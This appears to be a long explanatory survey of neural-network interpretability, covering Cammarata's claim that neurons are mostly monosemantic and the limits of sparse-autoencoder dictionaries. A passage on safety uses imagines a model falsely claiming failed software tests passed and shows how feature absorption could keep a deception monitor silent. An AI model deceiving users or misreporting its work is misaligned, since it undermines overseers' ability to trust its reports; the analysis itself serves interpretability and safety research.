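The most prominent challenge to the superposition account comes from Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire who helped develop the account. He co-wrote the 2020 paper *Zoom In*, which introduced some of the best-known examples of polysemantic neurons. On 15 October 2026, he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others had misread those examples. He calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis.

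The most famous example is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, which responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In* presented it as a mixture of unrelated concepts. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also responds to fox faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* adds that V-shaped flames activate it and rounded shapes reduce its activation.

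These additional cases are the best part of the argument because a V-shape description, unlike a "cat and car" description, gives a reason to expect a response to pool tables. The old description is still true, though. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is their common feature. A later layer that has to distinguish cats from cars still needs information from other neurons.

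Cammarata also reinterprets a circuit from *Zoom In* in which a car feature appears to spread across several dog neurons. He and Chris Olah originally thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover, but he now reports that no later neuron reads the combination. If he is right, the circuit fails Shi and colleagues' second condition, that a decoder recovers each feature. He adds that, as far as he knows, nobody has published a second circuit of the right kind.

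His experiments with retrained image models test the theory more directly. When he first studied InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in its last layer were interpretable. With architectural changes that help deep layers learn, but the same size and training data, he found 99 to 100% of them easily interpretable. He then trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. If networks respond to a shortage of neurons by combining unrelated concepts, the small versions should have had the strangest neurons. Instead, their neurons represented broader categories. For example, a small version had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger versions had neurons for specific cars.

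This is good evidence that some of the mess in InceptionV1 came from its architecture. It is less clear how far the evidence applies to language models, which handle a much wider range of rare and specific concepts than an image classifier does.

When a neuron still seems to have several meanings, Cammarata usually explains this as recursive generalisation. During training, the neuron extends from what it already detects to something related, and from there to something else, so each meaning is connected to the next even if nothing is common to all of them. One neuron began with the letters "iy", extended to "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

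This may explain why neurons look stranger than they are, but it makes the claim harder to test, because people are good at finding connections after the fact. In his newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an example from the essay that supports the claim, a neuron that fired mostly on "pr" but also on some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. Decoding the addresses and translating the Bengali produced "pr" words. A stricter test would be to write the description first and then check whether it predicts the neuron's responses to new text.

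### What the audit counted

The essay's main evidence on language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of its "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%.

A pole appears to be one end of a neuron's range, positive or negative. The V-shape neuron shows why someone might treat the two poles separately, since pointed shapes move its output in one direction and rounded shapes move it in the other. In Qwen3 and many other recent models, a neuron's output can be strongly negative or strongly positive, and each end may have its own meaning.

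Counting poles makes the result look better than counting neurons would. If one end of a neuron responds to legal language and the other to recipes, the neuron has two unrelated roles but counts as two poles with one role each. If 90% of poles were clean and the two ends of a neuron were independent, both ends would be clean in only about 81% of neurons.

"One main job" is also a matter of judgement. Cammarata writes that the percentages depend on how weak an activation must be for the audit to ignore it, and on what counts as one thing. Closely related idioms in two languages might count as one job or two. Weak activations tend to add related meanings, as when a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him. Cammarata examined small samples more closely and, counting only strong activations, put the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures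 closer to 97%.

The tools can also err in the other direction. One tool classified a neuron for the Titanic as having unrelated functions because it analyzed only the preceding text. The neuron was often predicting that "boat" would come next. Cammarata says he kept an overall figure mainly because early reviewers felt lost without one.

*NeuronScope* (2026) describes a system that does nearly the opposite. It breaks descriptions of a neuron into separate conditions, each of which a test could disprove, and groups similar conditions together. In its example, one neuron has two clusters of meaning, causation and the use of prepositions. A system designed to find distinctions will find more meanings than a reader looking for a common theme, so the same neuron could have one meaning in Cammarata's count and several in this one.

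Many readers compared the 90% with a 2023 result from a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, which found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Mowshowitz points out that the two figures aren't directly comparable. The model, the unit being judged and the standard for calling it interpretable all changed.

| Audit | Model | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI project, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | Neuron | About 1.7% interpretable |
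| Cammarata's re-examination, 2026 | GPT-2 XL | Neuron (random sample of 500) | About 70% with one main meaning |
| Cammarata's audit, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Neuron pole | About 90% with one main job |

The middle row, from Hindustan Times, is the most informative because it uses the same model as in 2023. It suggests that newer models account for only a small part of the apparent improvement. The rest comes from better tools, a looser standard or both, and these figures can't show how much each contributed. Sampling error is minor, at about 4 percentage points either way for 500 neurons.

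A technical companion paper is supposed to detail the language-model experiments and cover larger models, including Kimi K3. It had not appeared by 19 October. At that time, Cammarata and his colleagues still planned to publish technical results soon, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Until they do, outsiders cannot check how the audit's judgements were made.

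### How other researchers responded

Several people at OpenAI were enthusiastic. One of them, Dean W. Ball, suggested that the day might be among the most important in the history of deep learning. OpenAI had also been discussing acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Those talks are relevant context for the praise, though they don't show that it was insincere.

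Researchers outside the company were often more skeptical. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, put the share of a leading model's internal computation that anyone understands at under 0.01%. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 90% figure, because knowing what a neuron responds to is a small part of knowing how it works with the others to produce an answer.

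Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, found the essay interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture significantly. He thinks it defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him, IBTimes UK reports. He also notes that harmless parts can combine into something harmful. For example, a neuron for pointed objects and a neuron for socks might, when they fire together, play a part in a plan to take over the world.

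The objection matters because superposition is also a theory about combinations of neurons. If a model represents something with a particular combination, describing each neuron separately may miss it. Cammarata accepts that how much combinations matter is still an open question.

Even if every neuron had a single clear meaning, the model could still use superposition elsewhere. All 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL add their outputs to the same 1,600-dimensional vector, which later layers read. With 192 neurons per dimension, their output directions must overlap. If each neuron has its own meaning and later layers need to tell many of those meanings apart, the shared vector holds features in superposition. Cammarata's evidence therefore challenges the claim that individual neurons are arbitrary mixtures more strongly than it challenges the claim that models represent more features than they have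 dimensions.

### What clean neurons would mean for safety claims

If Cammarata is right that nearly every neuron in a large language model has a function people can describe, one obstacle to enumerative safety would disappear, because a researcher going through the neurons would know when her list was complete. There would also be no reconstruction error, since neurons are parts of the network, not an approximation to it. She would still need another method for the attention layers, which move information between tokens and don't contain neurons of this kind.

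It would probably help most with finding problems. Cammarata expects each neuron that researchers understand to narrow down the possible explanations of those around it. He also expects a concept such as deception to consist of smaller parts that nobody can predict without looking. He therefore thinks it may be easier to understand a whole network than to pick out one such concept. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* suggests that success might, for example, let researchers weaken the parts of a model that produce cheating, or monitor the model for deception while people use it. The piece also warns that Cammarata may be wrong, or may be right about neurons but wrong about what follows.

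A claim that no harmful mechanism exists would remain much harder to support. Exame notes that making models more legible does not show that researchers can identify or prevent every dangerous behaviour. In a model with a million poles, 20,000 to 40,000 would be unexplained if the share were still 2 to 4%. The explained poles could also behave unexpectedly through their weak activations and offshoots, since it is hard to predict from the label "iy" that a neuron will respond to "do it yourself". Even if every neuron were labelled correctly, later layers could still misread unusual combinations because they read the neurons through a shared vector.

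Researchers in that position could reasonably claim that they had found no neuron whose main function was to deceive users, but not that the model would never deceive users.

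## How much of a model do current feature dictionaries capture?

Nobody knows how many features a large language model has, so nobody can say what share of them a dictionary contains. Researchers instead measure how much a dictionary captures of other things, such as activation variance, the concepts on some list, or the model's ability to predict text. The same dictionary can score very differently on these measures.

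The best-known measurements date from 2024 and concern Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, which much stronger models have since replaced. The percentages are now mostly of historical interest, but the relationships behind them still bear on whether a larger dictionary could ever be complete.

### Which concepts get a latent?

For *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On a typical token, fewer than 300 latents were active, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance of that layer's activations. Many latents in the larger dictionaries were dead, meaning they did not activate on any of 10 million tokens.

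| Latents in the dictionary | Dead | Still active |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | about 12 million |

The largest dictionary had eight times as many latents as the middle one, but only about four times as many active ones. Some of the latents counted as dead may just activate rarely. A latent for something that occurs once in 100 million tokens has about a 90% chance of not activating in a sample of 10 million. Better training also reduces the number of dead latents. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died when they took no steps to prevent this, but only 7% died in their dictionary of 16 million, which left about 15 million active.

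To see which concepts the dictionaries had captured, Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 3 Sonnet a phrase naming a concept and noted the five most active latents on the last token. Claude then described each latent, and a person judged whether any description picked out the concept specifically. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name tens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found latents in the largest dictionary for only about 60% of the 32 boroughs.

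This figure is the share of boroughs that have their own latent, and the reconstruction may still contain the model's information about the others. The researchers give the example of New York City, which a dictionary could represent with one latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state. That is good enough for reconstructing activations, but less convenient for someone searching the dictionary for dangerous entries, since no entry would have the name she is looking for.

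Even when a concept has its own latent, that latent may not activate every time the concept appears. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), researchers had Claude rate 160,000 snippets of text for relevance to a concept and checked whether the corresponding latent was active on the relevant ones. The latents did not match the concepts perfectly. The researchers found some evidence that several latents share a broad topic between them, but they were unsure whether this fully explained the mismatch.

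### Why rare concepts need large dictionaries

The boroughs without a latent were probably the ones that appeared less often in the training data. Anthropic's researchers took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and counted how often each name occurred in text similar to the dictionaries' training data. Elements that appeared often in this text almost always had a latent, while those that rarely appeared usually did not.

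They then found the frequency at which a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent. For all three dictionaries, this frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of active latents. It was about once in a million tokens for the smallest dictionary and about once in 12 million for the largest.

Two steps can explain this relation. First, training rewards a dictionary for reducing its average error, so a latent helps more if it represents a common feature. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) analyzes the simplest case, in which every feature is either present or absent and needs one latent. In that case, a dictionary with N latents does best by representing the N most common features.

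The second step concerns how quickly features become rarer. In many collections, including the words of a language, the nth most common item is about 1/n as frequent as the most common one, a pattern called Zipf's law. If features follow it, the last feature to get a latent in a dictionary of N latents has a frequency proportional to 1/N. Anthropic's researchers offer the connection with Zipf's law only as speculation, but it fits their measurements.

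By this relation, finding a latent for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens requires a dictionary with about a billion active latents. It also requires more data. Gao and colleagues trained their GPT-4 dictionary on 40 billion tokens, in which such a concept would occur about 40 times. If learning a feature took 1,000 examples, the dictionary would need a trillion tokens.

Training compute is proportional to the number of latents multiplied by the number of tokens. Going from 12 million latents to a billion is an 83-fold increase, so if the number of tokens has to grow in proportion, compute rises about 7,000-fold. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed grew more slowly, roughly as the number of latents to the power 0.65, which would make the increase in compute about 1,500-fold. They add that this scaling cannot continue forever, because each latent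 would eventually have almost no data to learn from.

Based on their scaling results, Anthropic's researchers thought it quite likely that they had found orders of magnitude fewer features than exist even in the one layer they studied. Finding every feature in every layer with their methods would take much more computation than training Claude 3 Sonnet had taken, which they called untenable without far more efficient algorithms.

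Given the frequency relation, researchers may be able to find some rare features more easily by choosing what text to train a dictionary on. The dictionaries' training text was very similar to the model's, so the researchers could not tell whether a feature's frequency in one or the other mattered more. If frequency in the dictionary's training text matters most, researchers could find rare virology features, for example, by training a dictionary on a lot of virology text. But they would have to choose the subject in advance, which gives up part of the advantage dictionaries have over probes.

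The choice of training text matters for common features as well. Anthropic did not train its dictionaries on conversations in the format that Claude uses with its users, where most of its harmful behaviour would occur. The effect may be smaller than it seems, since some latents responded correctly to images even though the training data contained only text.

### The dark matter argument

In a note for Anthropic, Chris Olah tried to estimate how many of a model's features a dictionary misses. The dictionary had 13 million features, including some for San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections in the city. Olah reasoned that each neighbourhood must have at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks. If they all have features, Claude has at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary, or more than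 a billion, most of them very rare.

Chris Olah makes a similar argument about people. Claude knew who he was, but the researchers were nowhere near finding a "Chris Olah" feature. He also suggests that models may have features for individual passages they have memorised. These features could be extremely numerous and each extremely rare.

Olah compares the features that current dictionaries miss to dark matter, which astronomers cannot observe directly but can detect by its influence. Dictionaries find the most common features first, and better methods find rarer ones. The rarest might remain out of reach however much the methods improve, although he leaves open whether somebody will make dictionary learning orders of magnitude more efficient.

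The estimate depends on each coffee shop having its own feature. If the model instead combines more general features, as in the New York City example, it needs far fewer. So the argument makes a billion features plausible without showing that they exist.

Olah adds that the rare features would be less important because they are uncommon. That argument is reasonable if the aim is to explain most of what a model does, but it is less reassuring for a safety guarantee.

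### How a large loss can look small

Researchers also test a dictionary by replacing the model's activation at one layer with the dictionary's reconstruction, then running the remaining layers. If the reconstruction is missing information those layers use, the model's predictions get worse and its loss rises.

Researchers often report the result as "loss recovered", which compares the rise with what happens when they set the whole activation to zero:

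loss recovered = (L_zero − L_dictionary) / (L_zero − L_model)

By this measure, Gao and colleagues' dictionary of 16 million latents scored 98.2% on GPT-4. That score reflects the rise in loss when the dictionary was substituted into GPT-4, and they report that the same rise brought GPT-4's loss to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

Suppose, for example, that a model's loss is 2.00, and that it rises to 2.18 when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the activation and to 12.00 when the activation is set to zero. The dictionary recovers 9.82 of the 10 points of loss that zeroing adds, or 98.2%. The score is high mainly because zero is a poor baseline. The activation carries almost everything the model has worked out about the text so far, so zeroing it leaves the later layers with almost no information, and even a bad reconstruction is a huge improvement.

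The same dictionary scores lower against a more demanding baseline. It would recover 0.82 of a possible 1, or 82%, against a weak but working language model with a loss of 3.00.

A rise of 0.18 in loss can also represent a great deal of training. Loss falls slowly as developers use more compute, and near the end of training they may need ten times as much for a modest improvement. If that improvement is 0.18, the substitution raises the model's loss to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. Gao and colleagues prefer this comparison because it gives a more natural sense of how much the model has lost.

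The 10% is a share of training compute. It does not mean that the dictionary contains 10% of GPT-4's features or that GPT-4 keeps 10% of its abilities. A model trained with a tenth of the compute can still do most ordinary things, but it may lack the more advanced abilities that develop late in training, some of which are of particular interest to safety researchers.

Loss recovered is also an average over tokens. Suppose the reconstruction were perfect on 999 of every 1,000 tokens but raised the loss on the remaining one by 10. The average loss would rise by 0.01, and the dictionary in the example above would score 99.9%. A behaviour that depended on those rare tokens could disappear from the reconstruction with almost no effect on the score.

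Researchers can explain even less than a dictionary reconstructs. In a test on GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues used an automatic method to describe each latent by simple patterns of tokens. They then predicted the latent's activity from the description alone and ran the model on the predicted values. In the best case, the model predicted text better than a table of which token usually follows which, but most of what the dictionary had reconstructed remained unexplained. The method could express only very simple patterns, so a method that could express more complex ones would presumably explain more.

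*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that good performance in such tests does not guarantee that a second dictionary would find the same features.

### Does the error disappear as dictionaries grow?

If reconstruction error consisted only of features that the dictionary had not yet learned, then a large enough dictionary would eliminate it. The evidence suggests otherwise. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to the error of their GPT-4 dictionaries:

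share of variance unexplained = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)

C is the compute spent on training the dictionary, as a fraction of the compute spent on GPT-4. At C = 1, the curve gives 0.146, so about 15% of the variance would remain unexplained. The constant term means that 9% would remain even with unlimited compute. These figures extrapolate far beyond the dictionaries that Gao and colleagues trained and shouldn't be taken too literally. But the curve fitted the data substantially better with a constant term than without one. They suggest that activations may contain noise or other structure that is not a sum of sparse features.

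They also found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error when the number of active latents was fixed. Error also fell more slowly for larger models as the dictionaries grew. A dictionary of the same size and design will therefore probably explain less of a newer model if that model is larger.

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) measured how much of the error vector a linear function of the original activation could predict. They used public dictionaries for the language models Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. A linear function can predict errors that come from missing features, at least when the features do not interfere much. For example, suppose the dictionary lacks a single feature with value x and direction w, where w has length 1 and is at right angles to the other features. The error is then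 xw. The dot product of the activation with w is x, and multiplying x by w gives the error exactly.

About half of the error was linearly predictable from the activation, though the share ranged from 15% to 72% between dictionaries. The size of the error was easier to predict than its direction. A linear function of the activation explained 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's squared length.

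In the middle layers examined, the nonlinear part of the error stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, as long as the number of active latents per token stayed the same. Larger dictionaries reduced the total error by reducing the linear part. If the trend continued, larger dictionaries would not reduce the nonlinear part, and the fitted curve suggests that some linear error would also remain.

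Larger dictionaries also tended to do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones, which is a problem for anyone hoping to cover a model by adding latents.

Engels and colleagues found that the nonlinear part of the error affects the model's predictions, contributing to the rise in loss roughly in proportion to its size. They also trained new sparse autoencoders on each part of the error. Those trained on the nonlinear part reconstructed it less well and produced latents that were harder to interpret than those trained on the linear part, which suggests that the nonlinear part contains fewer ordinary features that a larger dictionary could find.

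The nonlinear part shrinks when researchers allow more latents to be active at once, although each token's description then becomes longer and less convenient. Choosing the active latents with a slower, more careful search instead of the usual encoder reduced it only slightly. Using the outputs of dictionaries from earlier layers reduced it more. So changing a dictionary's design may help where enlarging it doesn't.

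### Features that absorb many latents

The additional latents in a larger dictionary may also represent features the dictionary already captures. This can happen when a feature is a manifold, such as a curve or a surface, instead of a single direction. For example, some networks represent the days of the week on a circle.

Michaud and colleagues trained small sparse autoencoders to reconstruct points on a circle. Four latents, each covering part of the circle, were enough for a rough reconstruction. But the autoencoders could keep lowering their training loss slightly by using dozens of latents, each covering a smaller arc. A dictionary that uses many latents on a common manifold in this way has fewer left for rare features.

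Whether adding latents to a manifold reduces the loss more than using them for rarer features depends on two quantities. The first, α, describes how quickly features become rarer. The i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α). The second, β, describes how quickly the loss on a manifold falls as latents are added. With n latents, that loss is proportional to n^−β. When β is small, the loss falls slowly and the manifold can absorb many latents.

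If every feature is a manifold and β is larger than α, the number of features captured grows in proportion to the number of latents, N. If β is smaller than α, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α at 0.5 and β at 0.05, for example, a dictionary ten times as large captures five times as many features, and the share of latents that represent something new keeps falling as the dictionary grows.

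A single manifold can take up most of a dictionary's latents. In one simulation, Michaud and colleagues made the most common feature a manifold and gave every other feature one direction, with α at 0.5. A simulated dictionary of 100 million latents captured only 3 million features, and the other 97 million latents all went to the manifold.

A rough calculation with β at 0.05 shows why this allocation minimises the loss. Once the manifold has 97 million latents, adding another reduces the loss on it by only about one part in 5 billion. The feature ranked about 3 millionth is about 5 billion times rarer than the manifold, so giving it a latent would reduce the average loss by about the same amount, and giving one to any rarer feature would reduce it by less.

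Michaud and colleagues do not claim that real dictionaries behave this way. Their model assumes that different features occupy spaces at right angles, so it leaves out superposition. They also don't know α or β for real networks. Highly speculative estimates of α, based on how quickly language models improve with size, range from 0.07 to 0.34. For hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, the researchers measured a β of about 0.05, which is low enough to cause the problem.

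Michaud and colleagues' best counterargument is that real features vary in strength. Points on a hollow sphere are all the same distance from the centre, as though the feature were always equally active. When they let the distance vary, extra latents stopped helping the autoencoders after about two per dimension, one for each end of each axis. A circle would then absorb about four latents and a surface in eight dimensions about 16, a tiny fraction of a dictionary with millions of latents.

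They also looked for signs of the problem in real dictionaries. If many latents covered one low-dimensional manifold, their directions should be very close together. In dictionaries for Gemma 2, few latents had an extremely close neighbour. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 such latents, but in the one dictionary the researchers checked, the close neighbours were all dead. A dictionary for the image model InceptionV1 had a larger share of near-identical latents, but these may be duplicates.

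Across Anthropic's three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, the frequency a concept needed to have its own latent fell as fast as the number of active latents grew. If manifolds had taken most of the latents in the largest dictionary, that frequency should have fallen more slowly, so the result is some further reassurance. But it covers only a twelve-fold increase in active latents and four categories of concept, so manifolds could still take most of the latents in much larger dictionaries.

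### How often does a replacement model agree with the original?

The dictionaries so far describe activations at one layer, but explaining how a model reaches an answer requires following its computation through all the layers. *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, describes one way to do this. The researchers build a "replacement model" by swapping the parts of the original that contain neurons for a cross-layer transcoder.

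The transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it is trained to reproduce a computation instead of an activation. Its latents take the activation at one layer and predict what the parts of the model it replaces would have added at that layer and later ones. For a given prompt, researchers can then graph how the latents influenced one another and led to the answer. They developed the method on an 18-layer language model.

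The largest replacement model had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of prompts, according to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, an online summary of the work. This is far better than chance, since a language model's vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens. But on the other half, researchers who studied only the replacement model would be explaining an answer that the original did not give.

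A replacement model and the original model may predict the same token in different ways. Many next tokens are easy to predict, and the replacement model could get them right by a simpler method. To find out, researchers have to intervene on the original model and check whether its behaviour changes as the graph predicts.

The graphs also leave out part of the computation by design. The method takes the pattern of attention between tokens from the original model and holds it fixed. A graph can therefore show what the model did with a token it attended to, but not why it attended to that token.

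## Is there one correct list of features to cover?

The share of London boroughs that have their own latent is meaningful because London has exactly 32 boroughs. A similar share for a model's features would require a definite number of features, which may not exist.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, describes a blue square with two active latents. A dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, uses only one. Both reconstruct the activations equally well, so training for sparsity favours the nine-latent dictionary.

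Two properties with three possible values each can be described by a dictionary of the six individual values or one of their nine combinations. Whichever set is correct, the other dictionary contains none of the true features. Ten properties with ten possible values each have 100 individual values but 10 billion combinations, so an estimate that a model has billions of features may depend mostly on what the estimator counts as one feature.

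### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, a larger dictionary divides one latent into several narrower ones. For example, Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text. In a larger dictionary, it split into three latents, one each for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. This is often harmless, since a researcher can recognise all three and group them again.

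Feature splitting doesn't show that the model represents the finer distinctions. Shi and colleagues describe a test on artificial data with only two round clusters in 100 dimensions. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower training loss than the best possible dictionary of two latents.

Feature absorption is more troublesome for safety claims. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for cases in which a general latent fails to activate because a more specific one has taken over its role. Its main example is a latent for words that start with S, which does not activate on the word "short".

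Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. The activation is s on most S words and s + t on "short". In the absorbing dictionary, the "short" latent has the direction s + t, and the encoder of the "starts with S" latent takes the dot product of the activation with s − t, which is 1 on other S words and 0 on "short".

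| | Separate latents | Absorbing latents |
|---|---|---|
| Active on "sand" | "Starts with S" at 1 | "Starts with S" at 1 |
| Active on "short" | "Starts with S" at 1, "short" at 1 | "Short" at 1 |
| Total strength on "short" | 2 | 1 |
| Reconstruction | Exact | Exact |

Absorption therefore lowers the sparsity penalty at no cost in reconstruction. (Many SAEs require every direction to have length 1. The "short" latent then needs a strength of about 1.41, which is still less than 2.)

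Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by training small dictionaries on four artificial features at right angles in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, the dictionary recovered all four perfectly. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the dictionary showed absorption. These features were not in superposition, so absorption could remain a problem even in a model with a separate dimension for every feature.

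In the language model Gemma 2 2B, the "starts with S" latent was a fairly good classifier, with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 0.81. But it did not activate on "short", where a latent for that word activated instead. Disabling the "short" latent sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter. The "starts with S" component of that latent's direction was responsible, because disabling the latent had no significant effect once the researchers had removed that component.

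Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Average rates reached about 35% of the tokens a probe classified correctly, and were higher in wider and sparser dictionaries. These rates cover only the first-letter task and depend on thresholds the researchers set by hand. The method probably misses some absorption, because it counts only cases in which the main latents are completely inactive and one other latent dominates.

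### Why a silent latent is weak evidence

Suppose a safety team finds a latent that activates when a model deceives its user. They check that it is active on clear examples of deception and inactive on honest answers, then treat its inactivity in later conversations as evidence of honesty. If a narrower latent for "claiming that failed software tests passed" has absorbed the general one, the general latent will not activate when the model makes that false claim.

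More conversations of this kind won't help, because the error is systematic. Reading the texts that most activate the general latent won't help either, since they may all be genuine cases of deception. Disabling the general latent to see whether the model still deceives would also be misleading, because the narrower latent also supplies part of the deception direction.

The narrower latent is still in the dictionary, so someone who read every description might find it. But its description might mention only software tests, just as the latent for "short" seems to represent the word rather than its first letter. A probe trained on varied examples of deception would be a useful second check, since the probe outperformed the best latent in every dictionary in the first-letter experiments.

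Using a smaller dictionary to avoid absorption can cause the opposite error, called hedging. Shi and colleagues report that a dictionary with fewer latents than there are features can merge features that tend to occur together.

### Comparing dictionaries of different sizes

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit can be split into smaller ones). They tested completeness by adding latents from larger dictionaries to smaller ones trained on the same activations. If an added latent improves the reconstruction, the smaller dictionary was missing information.

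They found candidates using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. Of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary for GPT-2 small, 657 had no close match in a dictionary half the size. One of these responded to "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. Adding unmatched latents to the smaller dictionaries generally improved the reconstruction, so those dictionaries were incomplete.

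To test atomicity, the researchers trained a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 latent directions of a dictionary. This "meta-SAE" expressed each direction as a sum of about four directions from a list of 2,304. The "Einstein" latent became a combination of science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

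However, the meta-SAE explained only about 55% of the variance of the latent directions, so much of what distinguishes one latent from another remained unexplained. It also reconstructed a dictionary rather than the model's activations. Shi and colleagues point out that these tests don't show how the parts relate to the model's own units. The direction for "Einstein" might resemble the one for "scientist" simply because Einstein was a scientist, even if later layers use "Einstein" as a single unit.

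Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of atomic features. They studied only two language models, with dictionaries of up to 98,304 latents, and are uncertain whether canonical units exist at all.

### Training the same dictionary twice

Even dictionaries of the same size can differ. Training starts from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the seed and compared the results. For dictionaries with 131,000 latents trained on part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds.

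That figure does not hold for all dictionaries. Leask and colleagues had found matches for 94% of latents between two much smaller dictionaries. The type of dictionary also matters. Paulo and Belrose found that TopK dictionaries, which keep a fixed number of latents active, depended more on the seed than those trained with the older penalty on activation strength.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2 activations, using the same data in the same order, and estimated how often each latent reappears. They call a latent stable if at least 95% of the other runs contain a match, and unstable if at most 5% do. Their comparison of dictionary types, each with 16,384 latents, shows that the most reproducible type was also the worst at reconstruction:

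| Type | Average active latents | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

A match here means a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, which allows the two directions to differ by up to about 45 degrees. Random directions would be much further apart, but a stricter standard would lower the stable share. With longer training, the unstable share of the TopK dictionaries fell to about 8% at 10 billion tokens, then levelled off.

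Disabling unstable latents had little effect on the average reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers disabled four times as many of them as stable latents. Unstable latents activated less often and usually responded to surface details, such as fragments of words. They could still matter for a safety guarantee, like the rare features in Olah's dark matter argument.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable latents of different runs occupy similar subspaces (planes or their higher-dimensional equivalents), though the individual directions differ. They suggest that each run describes the same subspace with different axes. In a test with artificial data, they placed 80 features freely in 32 dimensions and another 20 in a single plane. The dictionaries recovered the 80 almost every time, while latents for the features in the plane reappeared in only about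 a quarter of runs.

This explanation is plausible, though the researchers don't claim it accounts for every unstable latent. The subspace is also large enough that we should expect some overlap between runs by chance. By the researchers' measure, unstable latents fill 59 to 65% of the available dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768.

Gerasimov and colleagues also built a more reproducible dictionary by pooling stable latents from several runs, and it explained nearly as much variance. But reproducible latents may not be the units the model itself uses. For example, if training favors absorption, the same absorption may occur in every run.

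### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

A dictionary can even produce convincing latents for an untrained network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model then described a sample of latents from each dictionary, and the researchers tested how well the descriptions predicted when the latents were active.

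In many settings, the trained and random models scored similarly, especially the larger ones. As a further control, the researchers replaced the input with noise that had no consistent relation to the words. Scores then fell to roughly chance, so the test can detect a complete absence of structure.

This is probably because text already has structure. A random network gives different activations to different words, and a dictionary can find latents for those words. In the random models, latents tended to respond to only one or a few tokens. In trained models, latents became less specific to particular tokens in later layers, as we would expect if those layers computed more abstract features.

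So a good description score is not enough to show that a latent reflects something the model learned, though the results don't show that latents from trained models are meaningless. Seed stability was more informative when Gerasimov and colleagues tested it on a random copy of GPT-2. Few latents reappeared across runs, although their descriptions could still score well.

### A matching direction may have a silent latent

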